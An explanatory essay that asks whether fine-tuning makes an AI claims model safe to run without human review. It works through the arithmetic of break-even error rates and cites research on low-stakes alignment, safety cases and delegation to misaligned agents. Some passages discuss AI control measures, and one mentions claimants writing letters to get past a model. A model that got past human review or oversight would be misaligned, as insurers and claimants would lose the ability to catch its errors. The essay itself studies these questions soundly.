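# Whether fine-tuning an AI model for a single task makes it safe to leave unsupervised

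## What fine-tuning is, and what it means to delegate a task without supervision

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model on examples of a particular task, or on feedback about its attempts at that task. Organisations use it to turn a general language model, which can write about almost anything, into one that does a single job well. The insurer Travelers, for instance, has announced TravelersLLM, a model for underwriting analysis and research. Forrester's *the market is finally making fine tuned models happen* counts it among several that companies have built by training open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) on their own data.

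Once a model like this does well in tests, somebody has to decide whether people should keep checking its work. An insurer, for example, might fine-tune a model to approve or deny claims and find that it agrees with the best adjusters on nearly every test case. Whether the adjusters can then stop checking its decisions depends partly on what the training does to the model and partly on what "stop checking" means in practice.

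### From a general model to a claims model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. This gives it broad knowledge but doesn't train it for a specific job. An explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, might respond to a question about the capital of France with "(2 points)", because such questions most often appear on exams. Most commercial models now also receive general fine-tuning on instructions and answers. The insurer's own fine-tuning comes after that.

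The insurer begins by collecting past claims and pairing each with the decision it now considers correct. The set can be small, because the model already has language and background knowledge to build on. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) used about 29,000 examples from a public dataset to train small models to flag unsafe prompts. When they audited the dataset, they found that 219 of its 1,964 test prompts also appeared in the training file, 34 of them with a different label. An insurer's archive may well be messier. Training doesn't separate good decisions from bad ones, so if adjusters often made a certain mistake, the model learns to make it too.

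Training then compares the model's predictions with the recorded decisions. The usual measure of the mismatch, the loss, is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and $N$ is the number of examples. For claim $x_i$, $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the correct answer $y_i$. The loss is large when the correct answer gets a low probability. If the right decision is the single token "deny" and the model gives it a probability of 0.95, that claim adds 0.05 to the sum. At 0.6 it adds 0.51, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. An optimiser calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the loss, makes a small change whose size depends on a setting called the learning rate, and repeats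 this over the whole set of examples.

The formula has no term for money, so a wrong decision on a 300-dollar windscreen adds as much to the loss as an equally confident wrong decision on a 300,000-dollar house fire, unless the insurer weights its examples. CSET also points out that the standard methods of supervised fine-tuning give developers no way to train a model to avoid especially bad outputs.

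### Updating all the weights, or a few

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory. The leading cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small adapter beside them. Where the general model uses a matrix of weights $W$, the adapted one uses

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

with $\gamma$ a constant and $B$ and $A$ two thin matrices. Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so about 16.8 million numbers. With an adapter of rank 16, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096. That leaves 131,072 numbers to train, under 1% of the original. $B$ starts at zero, so before the first step the adapted model is identical to the general one. A server can hold one copy of the general model and attach a claims adapter for one request and a different adapter for the next.

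The saving need not reduce accuracy. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, using adapters of rank 1 to 512. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. Alderete and colleagues at first found full fine-tuning ahead by 2 to 3 percentage points, but on one of their two model types the gap closed once they used the same search to pick the learning rate for both methods. Careful tuning of settings such as the learning rate probably matters more to the insurer than the choice of method.

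In LoRA fine-tuning, every output comes from the sum of the frozen $W$ and the trained update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers the intuition that, because $W$ is frozen, fine-tuning only adjusts how the model combines what it already "knows", which is a decent first picture but too reassuring. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that early LoRA fine-tuning at Thomson Reuters improved the target tasks while other capabilities deteriorated. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, so two claims models with the same test score may still differ internally.

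### Training on scores instead of answers

Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the recorded answer with a grader, which is a program or a second model that scores whatever the model produces. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes the loop. The platform samples several responses to each prompt, the grader scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely. In symbols, training tries to raise the expected score

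$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

where $R$ is the grader's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, averaged over the prompts. A common refinement, which Thinking Machines Lab used, subtracts the group's average from each score. If four attempts at one claim score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.625. The two attempts above it become more likely, and the one that scored 0 gets the strongest push down.

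Thinking Machines Lab estimated that each attempt yields only about one bit of information this way, so a run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provided about 320,000 bits. Even the smallest possible adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters, and in these experiments such adapters did as well as full fine-tuning.

What the model learns then depends on the grader. In OpenAI's worked example, a model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy with a verdict (yes, no or needs review) and an explanation, and the grader gives half the score to each. A response with the wrong verdict can still earn up to half the score for its explanation, which the company may or may not want. An insurer could write a grader that penalises a wrongly denied fire claim fifty times as heavily as a mishandled windscreen claim. For anyone worried about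 serious errors, that is an advantage over training the model to imitate past decisions. But the penalty only affects mistakes the model makes during training, and the rarest ones may hardly come up.

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will run only until OpenAI retires the base model they were built on. An insurer that rents its claims model on these terms does not control how long the model it tested will be available. When OpenAI retires the base model, the insurer will need a new model, which its old tests do not cover.

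### What comes out of the training

Both kinds of training alter the model's tendencies but leave it a general model. CSET notes that fine-tuning keeps models from expressing harmful capabilities in most circumstances but does not remove those capabilities. Later fine-tuning can undo the effect, sometimes by accident. The claims model can presumably still write a sonnet, and when it processes a claimant's letter, it still draws on everything it absorbed in pre-training, including material unrelated to insurance.

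Developers can restrict a model's output. Some of the models that Alderete and colleagues trained end in a classification head, an added final layer that can produce only one of two labels. Other systems force the answer into a fixed format. These restrictions guarantee that the output has the form of a claims decision, but not that the decision is based on the policy and the facts of the claim.

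### Delegation and the degrees of oversight

The words "supervised" and "unsupervised" often cause confusion because they mean different things in training and in delegation. In supervised fine-tuning, "supervised" means that each training example is labelled with its correct answer, not that a person watches the model at work. Unsupervised learning is training on data without labels. Delegating a task unsupervised means letting the model's output take effect without a person checking that case first. An insurer can therefore train a model with supervised fine-tuning and then delegate a task to it unsupervised.

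*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating a task that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. The claims model only partly fits this definition. The insurer can give it the authority to deny a claim, but accountability stays with the insurer because nobody can sue or dismiss a model.

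How much a person sees can vary a good deal:

| Degree of oversight | Claims that a person sees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case review | All of them | Before the decision takes effect |
| Deferral | Those the model is unsure of | Before the decision takes effect |
| Event-triggered monitoring | Those that set off an alarm, such as a complaint | Usually afterwards |
| Audit | A random sample | Usually afterwards |
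| None | None | Never |

Insurers can combine these arrangements, for instance by deferring doubtful claims and auditing the rest. Most of the arrangements in the table are unsupervised delegation. Under deferral, the claims that the model lets through take effect unchecked. An insurer that audits one claim in a hundred is also delegating without supervision. It will notice if the error rate climbs, but too late for the claimants whose claims were already wrongly decided.

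Tomašev and colleagues think the right degree depends on the task. They list about a dozen characteristics, of which three matter most for the insurer. Criticality is how bad a failure would be, verifiability is how easily someone can check the result, and reversibility is how far the task's effects can be undone. Drafting an email to a claimant is harmless, but sending it is hard to undo. They would grant an AI agent standing permissions for routine tasks with low stakes and reversible effects. In fields such as healthcare, they want permission granted for one task at a time, with mandatory human approval where appropriate. They would let short, predictable and unimportant tasks skip these procedures, because the overhead would exceed the value of the task.

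In this scheme, agents with a high reputation also work with minimal intervention, so a model can gain some freedom by performing well. The proposal is a design argument with no experiments to support it, and it mainly concerns a future market in which AI agents hire one another. It still gives the insurer a usable list of questions, most of them about claims and few about how the model was trained.

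Supervised delegation is a proposal from AI alignment research (the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend) to train systems that fall between a tool with fixed functions and an autonomous agent with its own goals. Such a system acts on request and uses judgement within the scope of the request, but has no lasting goals beyond it. Supervision here means that users keep evaluating what the system does and developers use those evaluations in further training. The proposal includes this because training data rewards some behaviour nobody intended, and developers cannot foresee every situation in which this will matter. It is meant for far more general systems than a claims model, and the worry about stray goals applies only weakly to such a model. The cycle of evaluation and retraining is more relevant, because if the adjusters stop checking the model's work, the insurer also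 loses its best source of corrected examples for the next round of fine-tuning.

### Two positions on the claims model

Many people would say that a model trained and tested on one narrow job deserves the same trust as any other specialised tool. Nobody re-adds a calculator's sums, and no post office has a clerk reread every envelope after the sorting machine. Sorting machines do make mistakes, but people trust them because their performance in that single use has been measured, and a claims model can earn trust the same way. On this view, the model's other abilities don't matter because the job never uses them. Human adjusters also make mistakes, and a tired reviewer who approves everything adds little besides cost.

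Opponents accept that fine-tuning makes errors rarer, but they deny that this makes a model safe to leave unsupervised on its own, because the remaining errors are just as harmful. A family whose fire claim the model wrongly denies is just as badly off whether such errors happen once in fifty cases or once in five thousand. If an error does enough harm relative to the effort of checking, someone should still check, and that threshold can be calculated. Opponents also tend to distrust the comparison with tools. A calculator takes only numbers, while the claims model takes any text a claimant sends, so its tests can cover only a small fraction of the inputs it will receive.

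The two sides largely agree on the extreme cases. Hardly anyone wants a person to approve every expense memo, and few defenders of the tool comparison would let an untried model deny cancer treatment without review. They disagree about the cases in between, where the answer depends on the particular job. An insurer can justify trusting the model only if the test claims resemble next year's claims and the remaining errors are minor, reversible or very rare. Human review is worth keeping only if reviewers notice the errors put in front of them. If they mostly approve the model's decisions without checking them, the errors do as much harm as before and the insurer also pays for the review.

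## Working out how low the error rate must be

Whether human review is worth paying for is largely a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an insurer's fine-tuned model decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 2% of them wrong. An adjuster can check a claim for 4 dollars and catches 80% of the model's errors. Review would then be worth paying for on house fire claims but not on windscreen claims, because a wrong decision about a house fire costs much more.

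### The break-even error rate

Write $p$ for the model's error rate, $C$ for the cost of an error that takes effect, $r$ for the cost of reviewing one claim, and $d$ for the catch rate, the share of the model's errors that a reviewer notices and corrects. An unreviewed claim costs the insurer $pC$ in errors on average. With review, the insurer pays $r$ every time and still bears the errors that the reviewer misses, which comes to $r + (1-d)pC$. Review is the cheaper option when $r + (1-d)pC < pC$. Rearranged, that is

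$$p > \frac{r}{dC}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. Above it, reviewing a claim saves more than it costs.

Suppose a wrong decision costs 50 dollars, which is about right for a windscreen claim that takes a phone call and a second payment to fix. The break-even error rate is then 4/(0.8 × 50), or 10%, and a model that errs on 2% of claims is well below it. If a wrong decision costs 20,000 dollars, the break-even rate drops to 0.025%, or 25 errors in 100,000 claims. At 2%, the model makes 2,000 errors, 80 times the break-even number.

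| | Error costs 50 dollars | Error costs 20,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even error rate | 10% | 0.025% |
| Yearly cost without review | 100,000 dollars | 40 million dollars |
| Yearly cost with review | 420,000 dollars | 8.4 million dollars |

A model that got 99.9% of claims right would still err at four times the acceptable rate for the expensive claims. At a 2% error rate, supervision breaks even when an error costs 250 dollars. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an essay on measuring the time AI saves, recommends publishing such a break-even price so that readers who know their own stakes can decide for themselves.

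Factories have used nearly the same rule for decades. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes the version by W. Edwards Deming, the American quality-control statistician. A company divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad one. If the share of defective parts is higher than the result, it should inspect every incoming part. Otherwise it should inspect none. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit, at 0.30 dollars each. Repairing a set with a bad circuit cost 30 dollars, so testing was worthwhile only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, and with 60 circuits in a set, the company was wasting nearly 18 dollars per television. At a department store, a check cost 0.25 dollars and a mistake cost 500, so checking every transaction saved money even though only one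 in a thousand was wrong.

Deming's rule doesn't include a catch rate because it assumes that inspection finds every defect. It also assumes that the process is stable and that someone keeps taking enough samples to confirm this. Companies were supposed to improve the process until they could stop inspecting every item. Papadakis, a supervisor of inspection technology, applied the rule to several manufacturing cases and found that some needed full inspection indefinitely.

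### What fine-tuning changes in the formula

Of the four quantities, fine-tuning directly changes only $p$. The cost of a review depends on adjusters' wages and how long they need, the catch rate depends on the adjusters, and the cost of an error depends on the claim. If the general model erred on 10% of claims and fine-tuning cut that to 2%, the insurer has avoided four-fifths of its losses. But the break-even error rate for the expensive claims is still 0.025%. Knowing that a model was fine-tuned therefore doesn't help the insurer work out how low the error rate must be.

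Even $p$ can be misleading when some errors cost more than others. Suppose that 1,980 of the 2,000 errors cost 50 dollars each and the other 20 cost 20,000 dollars each. The 20 serious errors then account for 400,000 of the 499,000 dollars lost. If more fine-tuning halves the number of cheaper errors but doesn't reduce the serious ones, the error rate falls from 2% to about 1%, but the total cost falls by only about 10%. This could easily happen, because the usual training loss gives serious errors no extra weight.

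The remedy is to apply the rule separately to each type of claim. If all 20 serious errors fall among 5,000 house claims, the error rate there is at least 0.4%, or 16 times break-even. Checking those 5,000 claims costs 20,000 dollars and prevents 320,000 dollars of losses. The remaining 95,000 can go through unchecked. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements, and concludes that no single threshold suits document fields whose errors, review costs and reviewers differ.

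The 4 dollars may also be too low for the claims that matter most. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, contrasts work such as extracting fields from a form, where checking costs much less than doing the job, with judgement-heavy work, where it costs nearly as much. If an adjuster needs 60 dollars' worth of time to check a house-fire claim properly, the break-even error rate for a 20,000-dollar error rises from 0.025% to 0.375%. Review still pays, but by a much smaller margin. Scarce reviewers raise the cost further, because checking one draft delays everything else in the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this delay and finds that below a certain error risk, a review isn't worth it.

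### When the argument for oversight fails

The argument fails most clearly when $p$ is below break-even. It already is for windscreen claims, so an insurer that checks them spends 400,000 dollars to prevent 80,000 dollars of losses. For the expensive claims, $p$ would have to fall by a factor of 80, and proving that it had would take a great deal of testing.

Errors that someone can undo cost less, which raises the break-even error rate. If the model wrongly denies a family's fire claim, but the family can call and get the money the next day, the error costs perhaps 50 dollars instead of 20,000. If half of such families accept the denial without calling, though, the average error still costs about 10,000 dollars and the break-even rate is only 0.05%. Even a generous appeals process may lower $C$ very little if few people use it.

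Review is also pointless if reviewers catch too few errors, and the minimum depends on the stakes. Setting $p$ at 2% and solving for $d$ gives a minimum catch rate of $r/(pC)$. For 20,000-dollar errors that is 1%, so even a very inattentive adjuster is worth paying, but for 300-dollar errors it is 67%. The 80% catch rate assumed here matches the one in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the American food-assistance programme in which reviewers correct that share of the real errors an AI system flags. Lowering the rate to 60% cut the number of jurisdictions that reached the study's target through AI-only review to 17, and raising it to 100% gave 21. All of these rates are assumptions about reviewers rather than measurements of them.

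Reviewers can do harm as well. Lonkar lists errors introduced during review among the things the simple rule leaves out, and they turn out to matter a lot for very accurate models. Let $f$ be the share of correct decisions that a reviewer wrongly overturns, and suppose that such a mistake costs as much as one of the model's. Review then pays when

$$p > \frac{r/C + f}{d + f}$$

With $f$ at 0.5%, the break-even error rate for 20,000-dollar errors is 0.65% instead of 0.025%. Costlier errors barely lower this threshold, because as $C$ grows it falls only towards $f/(d+f)$, here 0.62%. A model that errs on 2% of claims still needs the review, but at an error rate of 0.5% it would be better to drop these particular reviewers, however much each error costs. This is probably the best argument this arithmetic gives for delegation, and it gets stronger as models improve.

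### Settings where only the average matters

The break-even rule treats $p$ as fixed, but next year's claims may differ from those the model learned from. Such changes do little damage in settings that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in 2021 as low-stakes. In these settings, people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. Windscreen claims seem to fit this description.

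Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate the formal version. Let $T$ be the number of decisions the system makes. Let $\rho$ be the most that any one decision can change the total value of the outcome, counting its later consequences and assuming that every later decision is a good one. Let $k$ be the latency, the number of decisions that pass before training catches up with what happened. With a perfect training objective, the system's total shortfall compared with an aligned one can stay within

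$$O\left(\rho k \sqrt{T}\right)$$

where the $O$ means "up to a constant factor". The total grows with the square root of $T$, so four times as many decisions allow only twice the shortfall, and the average shortfall per decision halves.

Suppose a hailstorm produces a kind of roof claim that the model has never seen, and it gets most of them wrong. Even if nobody foresaw the storm, the insurer can work out the correct decisions, add them to the training data and retrain, which makes the errors rarer. Until the retraining takes effect, the insurer can lose at most $\rho k$. With 100,000 claims a year and nightly retraining, $k$ is about 274. A day's errors would then cost at most 13,700 dollars if each one costs 50 dollars, but could cost nearly 5.5 million if each one costs 20,000.

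The bound is of little use to an insurer as a guarantee. Ignoring the constant factor, it comes to about 4.3 million dollars in the first year for 50-dollar errors and nightly retraining, when getting every claim wrong would cost 5 million. The mathematics also covers only convex losses, which have a single valley for the optimiser to descend into. The losses of neural networks don't have that shape, though Christiano argued informally that something similar should hold for them. Only the qualitative point remains, that cheap errors and fast retraining make unfamiliar inputs tolerable.

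Even that protection depends on continued retraining, which many insurers aren't set up to do. An insurer that fine-tunes a model once and then leaves it alone doesn't get the protection, and one that relies on OpenAI's platform will lose it when the platform stops taking training jobs. Retraining also needs corrected examples, so adjusters would still have to review a sample of cases. The low-stakes argument therefore supports replacing case-by-case review with an audit, but not removing the adjusters.

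Retraining comes too late to help if one decision can do lasting damage. Buhl and colleagues' proposal concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and their argument that its error rate will stay low relies on training it throughout its use. They acknowledge that this step fails where even a few errors can do great harm, so they design the setting to keep the stakes down. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, for example 12 hours, after which the developers reset the datacentre. An insurer could similarly reduce $\rho$ without changing the model, by holding every denial for a week before it takes effect or by capping the amounts that the model may decide.

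*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies what happens when nobody can lower the stakes. In its model, a learner faces a series of decisions and can either act or ask a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which means any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. The learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities. At 99.999% per decision, the chance of getting through 100,000 decisions unharmed is about 37%. The total risk therefore has to stay small, and a falling average error rate isn't enough to ensure that. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that the same objective also describes limiting total irreversible damage, which fits an insurer better than a single catastrophe does.

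Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner must either ask its mentor for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, and what was safe in one case is nearly as safe in similar cases, they prove that an algorithm can ask for help less and less often while its extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero. This gives some support to delegation, but the algorithm is safe because it asks for help when a case is unlike those the mentor has already handled, and fine-tuning on past claims doesn't by itself teach a model to do that.

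Christiano also cautioned that even when stakes are low, harm can build up in thousands of small pieces, none of which matters alone, if people don't understand what the system is doing. If the claims model underpaid every windscreen claim by 5 dollars, claimants would together lose 500,000 dollars a year. Hardly anyone would complain about 5 dollars, so an insurer that learns of errors only through complaints would never retrain the model on these.

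### Delegating any problem, or one kind of problem

The arithmetic so far compares a model with and without a reviewer. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal answer to the more general question of when someone should delegate a decision to an agent whose beliefs or goals differ from their own. The answer depends heavily on how much the person delegates.

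Their principal is a person choosing whether to delegate, and their agent is the AI system. Both maximise expected utility. Under universal delegation, the principal would rather leave any decision problem whatever to the agent than choose for herself. If the two share the same values, a theorem from earlier work shows that this is equivalent to total trust. For every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$,

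$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \ge t\right] \ge t$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the principal's expectation and $\mathbb{E}$ the agent's. In words, whenever she learns that the agent expects at least $t$, she must come to expect at least $t$ as well.

Herrmann and colleagues then let the values differ, and prove that universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment. Once the principal learns what the agent believes and wants, she must agree with its preferences between any two actions. The proof, in the extended version of the paper (2025), starts with a situation in which she would prefer action $a$ and the agent would choose $b$. It then constructs a problem in which the two actions have different consequences only in that situation, so delegating the problem can only hurt her. Universal delegation covers every problem, including this one, so a single disagreement rules it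 out.

The principal and the agent can disagree much more when the range of problems is narrower. For example, suppose the principal thinks rain is 50% likely. Someone will offer her a bet that pays $1-x$ if it rains and loses $x$ if it doesn't, but she doesn't yet know $x$. The agent will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. The principal considers the agent far too cautious. She is certain that it will rain if the agent says 60% and that it won't if the agent says 40%.

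On her own, she takes the bet whenever $x$ is below 0.5. The agent takes it whenever $x$ is below its own estimate. The table below shows the expected winnings in each case, and its last column is for a principal who hears the agent's estimate and then chooses.

| Price $x$ | Principal decides alone | Agent decides | Principal decides after hearing the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
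| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Delegating is never worse than deciding alone, and it is better for prices between 0.4 and 0.6. The principal and the agent still disagree in some cases. At a price of 0.90, if the agent estimates a 60% chance of rain, the principal knows that it will rain and would take the bet, but the agent turns it down. This disagreement would rule out universal delegation, but here it leaves her no worse off than deciding alone. The last column shows that if looking at the agent's estimate is free, a principal who knows how the agent tends to go wrong does at least as well by using the estimate and making the decision herself as by delegating, and sometimes does better.

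In the rain bet, principal and agent want the same thing and differ only in their beliefs. To illustrate conflicting values, the paper uses a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice receives the contents if someone opens it. Opening it earns her 2 on average, so on her own she would always open it. Bob knows one value that isn't in the box, and if he shared her preferences, leaving the choice to him would earn her 2.33. But Bob also gets a private bonus of 4 for opening the box or, equally often, a private penalty of 3. These change his choices enough to lower her average to 1.92, so Alice should keep the decision. If the bonus and penalty were only 0.5 each, they would never change what Bob does, and Alice would get the full 2.33 even though Bob would still be misaligned.

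Herrmann and colleagues allow delegation whenever the agent's expected losses, over the problems that are likely to come up, are no greater than the principal's own. Defenders of narrow delegation therefore don't have to show that a claims model shares the insurer's values, or that it would behave well if put in charge of a hospital. If the model only decides windscreen claims, "you wouldn't trust it with everything" is not a valid objection.

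The theory doesn't cover fine-tuning or establish that any particular model qualifies. The insurer has to know which claims are likely to come up, and delegation can change them. Herrmann and colleagues make the related point that an agent with more options (what they call reach) will meet different problems from the principal's. The claims may change even if the model has no new options, because once claimants realise that no person reads their letters, some will start writing letters designed to get past the model. The theory also compares the agent with the principal acting alone, which for an insurer means comparing the model with an unaided adjuster. A model can easily outperform the adjuster and still be worth checking at 4 dollars a claim.

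### What an expected cost leaves out

The formula needs a single value for $p$, but an insurer never knows the true error rate. Suppose it is 90% confident that the model's error rate on 20,000-dollar decisions is 0.01%, safely below break-even, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the claims have changed and the rate is now 2%. The expected error rate is then 0.21%, more than eight times break-even, so the insurer should keep reviewing even though review is probably unnecessary. Keeping review would waste 240,000 dollars a year if the lower rate is right, while dropping it would cost 31.6 million if the higher rate is right. Dropping review therefore makes sense only if the chance of the higher rate is below about 0.75%.

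Lijo finds the same asymmetry in a model where reviewers choose how long to check. When errors are common enough to be worth looking for, underestimating their rate tenfold wastes nearly five times as much time as overestimating it tenfold. Lijo also tested overconfidence on an AI reviewer, which checked AI-written briefs containing nine figures from company filings. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking everything was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5%. When told the true rate, the reviewer followed the arithmetic quite closely. At 2% it skipped all checks in three cases out of four, and from 10% upwards it always checked everything. But when Lijo told it that the rate was 3% and the true rate was 30%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 briefs. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40, compared with none when the reviewer knew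 the true rate. Adding a warning that the 3% was unverified barely helped, since in 26 of 40 briefs the reviewer repeated the warning and then checked nothing. The experiment covers one model with time values written into its instructions and did not test people, but it shows how following a break-even rule closely leads to bad decisions when the estimate of $p$ is bad.

Expected cost also doesn't reflect whether errors are spread out or happen all together. If the model's errors are independent, the insurer can expect about 2,000 a year, give or take a hundred. But a model could also be perfect in 49 years out of 50 and, in the other year, misread a clause that applies to every claim. It would have the same average number of errors and the same expected loss, but at 20,000 dollars per error, the bad year would cost 2 billion dollars, which might well put the insurer out of business. Human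 adjusters make mistakes too, but a hundred of them seldom all start making the same mistake at once.

Insurers worry about correlated losses when they sell cover to companies that use AI. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single loss of 400 million dollars but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims. The insurer Chubb warns in a guide for risk managers that AI errors replicate across transactions, which can make losses more correlated. This is a reason to keep some people checking the claims model's decisions even where the formula doesn't justify reviewing every case. Even a small audit can stop a misread clause from going unnoticed all year.

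The break-even rate also depends on whose costs go into $C$. If the model wrongly denies a family's fire claim and the family gives up, the insurer may lose nothing or even come out ahead. An insurer that counts only its own expenses might put $C$ at 50 dollars for a complaint, get a break-even rate of 10% and stop checking. Counting the family's 20,000-dollar loss lowers the break-even rate for the same model to 0.025%.

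The same problem arises inside the company. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how much to delegate to an AI system and how carefully to check it, considering only the downsides for the worker. Some of these workers rationally delegate more and check less than the institution would want, even though they are neither lazy nor biased. A tiny difference in how reliably a worker can verify the output may shift them from checking carefully to hardly checking at all. An adjuster whose bonus depends on claims closed per hour is in much the same position. The insurer may have budgeted for an 80% catch rate, but the adjuster has different incentives when deciding how much to check.

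## Measuring accuracy on the task, and on inputs from elsewhere

To measure its claims model's error rate, an insurer normally has the model decide a set of claims that it never saw in training, and adjusters compare its decisions with the right ones. Small fine-tuned models can do very well on tests like this, sometimes better than the largest general models. But the test claims usually come from the same archive as the training claims. A model that gets 2% of the test claims wrong may do much worse on claims from another region or year.

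### A small model that outperforms large ones

Preply, which sells online language lessons, wanted to show its English learners which points of grammar they had mastered. It began by prompting GPT-5.4, a large OpenAI model, but couldn't afford to do that for everyone. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026) describes the replacement, a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA. The smaller model now serves all the platform's English learners at about a sixteenth of the cost.

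The task is narrow but fiddly. Speech-recognition software transcribes the lesson, and another language model writes a corrected version of each thing the learner said. The fine-tuned model receives both versions. It has to list which of 34 grammar concepts the learner attempted, copy the exact words that use each one, mark each use as correct or incorrect, and explain the errors. For example, if a learner says "I have seen him yesterday", the model should copy "have seen", label it as the present perfect and mark it as incorrect.

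Much of the effort went into the training data. The team took 100,000 records that GPT-5.4 had annotated during the pilot, half chosen at random and half because they looked suspicious, such as long sentences with hardly any annotations. GPT-5.4 then reviewed every record using a list of grammatical elements that conventional parsing software had found and a list of the words that the correction had changed. A simple program rejected any annotation whose quoted words didn't appear in the learner's sentence. To make rare concepts and mistakes more common in the data, GPT-5.4 also wrote 90,000 artificial examples, following plans that specified which concepts to include and which to get wrong. Finally, the team removed duplicates and every sentence that also appeared in a test set.

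In each of the two test sets, two people annotated the sentences independently and a third settled their disagreements. The first set has 689 sentences and reflects ordinary traffic, in which about half the sentences contain a mistake. The second has 2,977 sentences, nearly all with mistakes, because missing a learner's mistake is the worst error the product can make.

Celikik and colleagues report precision, the share of the model's annotations that are right, and recall, the share of the human annotations that the model also found. They measure both under three increasingly strict criteria. The first requires only the right concept, the second also requires exactly the right words, and the third also requires the right verdict on whether the learner used the concept correctly. The results on ordinary traffic were as follows.

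| Criterion (precision / recall, %) | GPT-5.4, prompted | GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | Fine-tuned 0.8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 82.3 / 76.4 | 87.7 / 89.7 | 91.7 / 94.4 |
| Concept and exact words | 73.2 / 67.9 | 79.6 / 81.4 | 86.9 / 89.4 |
| Concept, exact words and verdict | 67.8 / 62.9 | 74.4 / 76.0 | 82.7 / 85.2 |

Before fine-tuning, the same small model had a recall of 0.2% on the strictest criterion, so nearly all of its ability at this task came from the training.

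### What the overall score leaves out

The model did much worse on learners' mistakes. On ordinary traffic, under the strictest criterion, it found only 55.6% of the uses that human annotators had marked as incorrect, while the published figures imply that it found about 91% of the correct ones. Only 592 of the 3,598 annotations mark incorrect uses, so the overall recall of 85.2% mostly reflects correct uses and overstates how well the model catches mistakes. Roughly half of everything it missed was a mistake by the learner. Some of these misses may be minor, because the model may have noticed the mistake but quoted a word too many.

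If 95% of an insurer's claims deserve approval, a model that approves everything is 95% accurate but misses every claim it should have denied. The insurer therefore needs separate error rates for wrongful approvals and wrongful denials, and for each type of claim.

Results also depend heavily on the training labels. Celikik and colleagues trained a second copy of the model on the pilot's original annotations, without the review or the artificial examples. Its precision on the strictest criterion was 56.6% and its recall 44.5%, which is worse than GPT-5.4, the model that had written those annotations. It found only 20.6% of the learners' mistakes. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of cleaning the labels from that of adding examples, but it shows that fine-tuning on a company's existing records can produce a worse system than prompting a large model. An insurer with messy records can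 expect to spend more time cleaning them than training the model.

The team applied the same recipe to Qwen3-0.6B, a slightly smaller model from the previous Qwen generation, and found a different kind of failure that was hard to predict from the loss. The smaller model's loss on held-out examples fell smoothly and levelled off 28.5% above the larger model's. On the second test set, however, 57.4% of its outputs were too malformed for the receiving program to read, compared with 0.03% for the larger model. The loss measures how well a model predicts each token when all the previous tokens are correct. In use, the model has to continue from its own previous tokens, and one misplaced separator can spoil the rest of the output.

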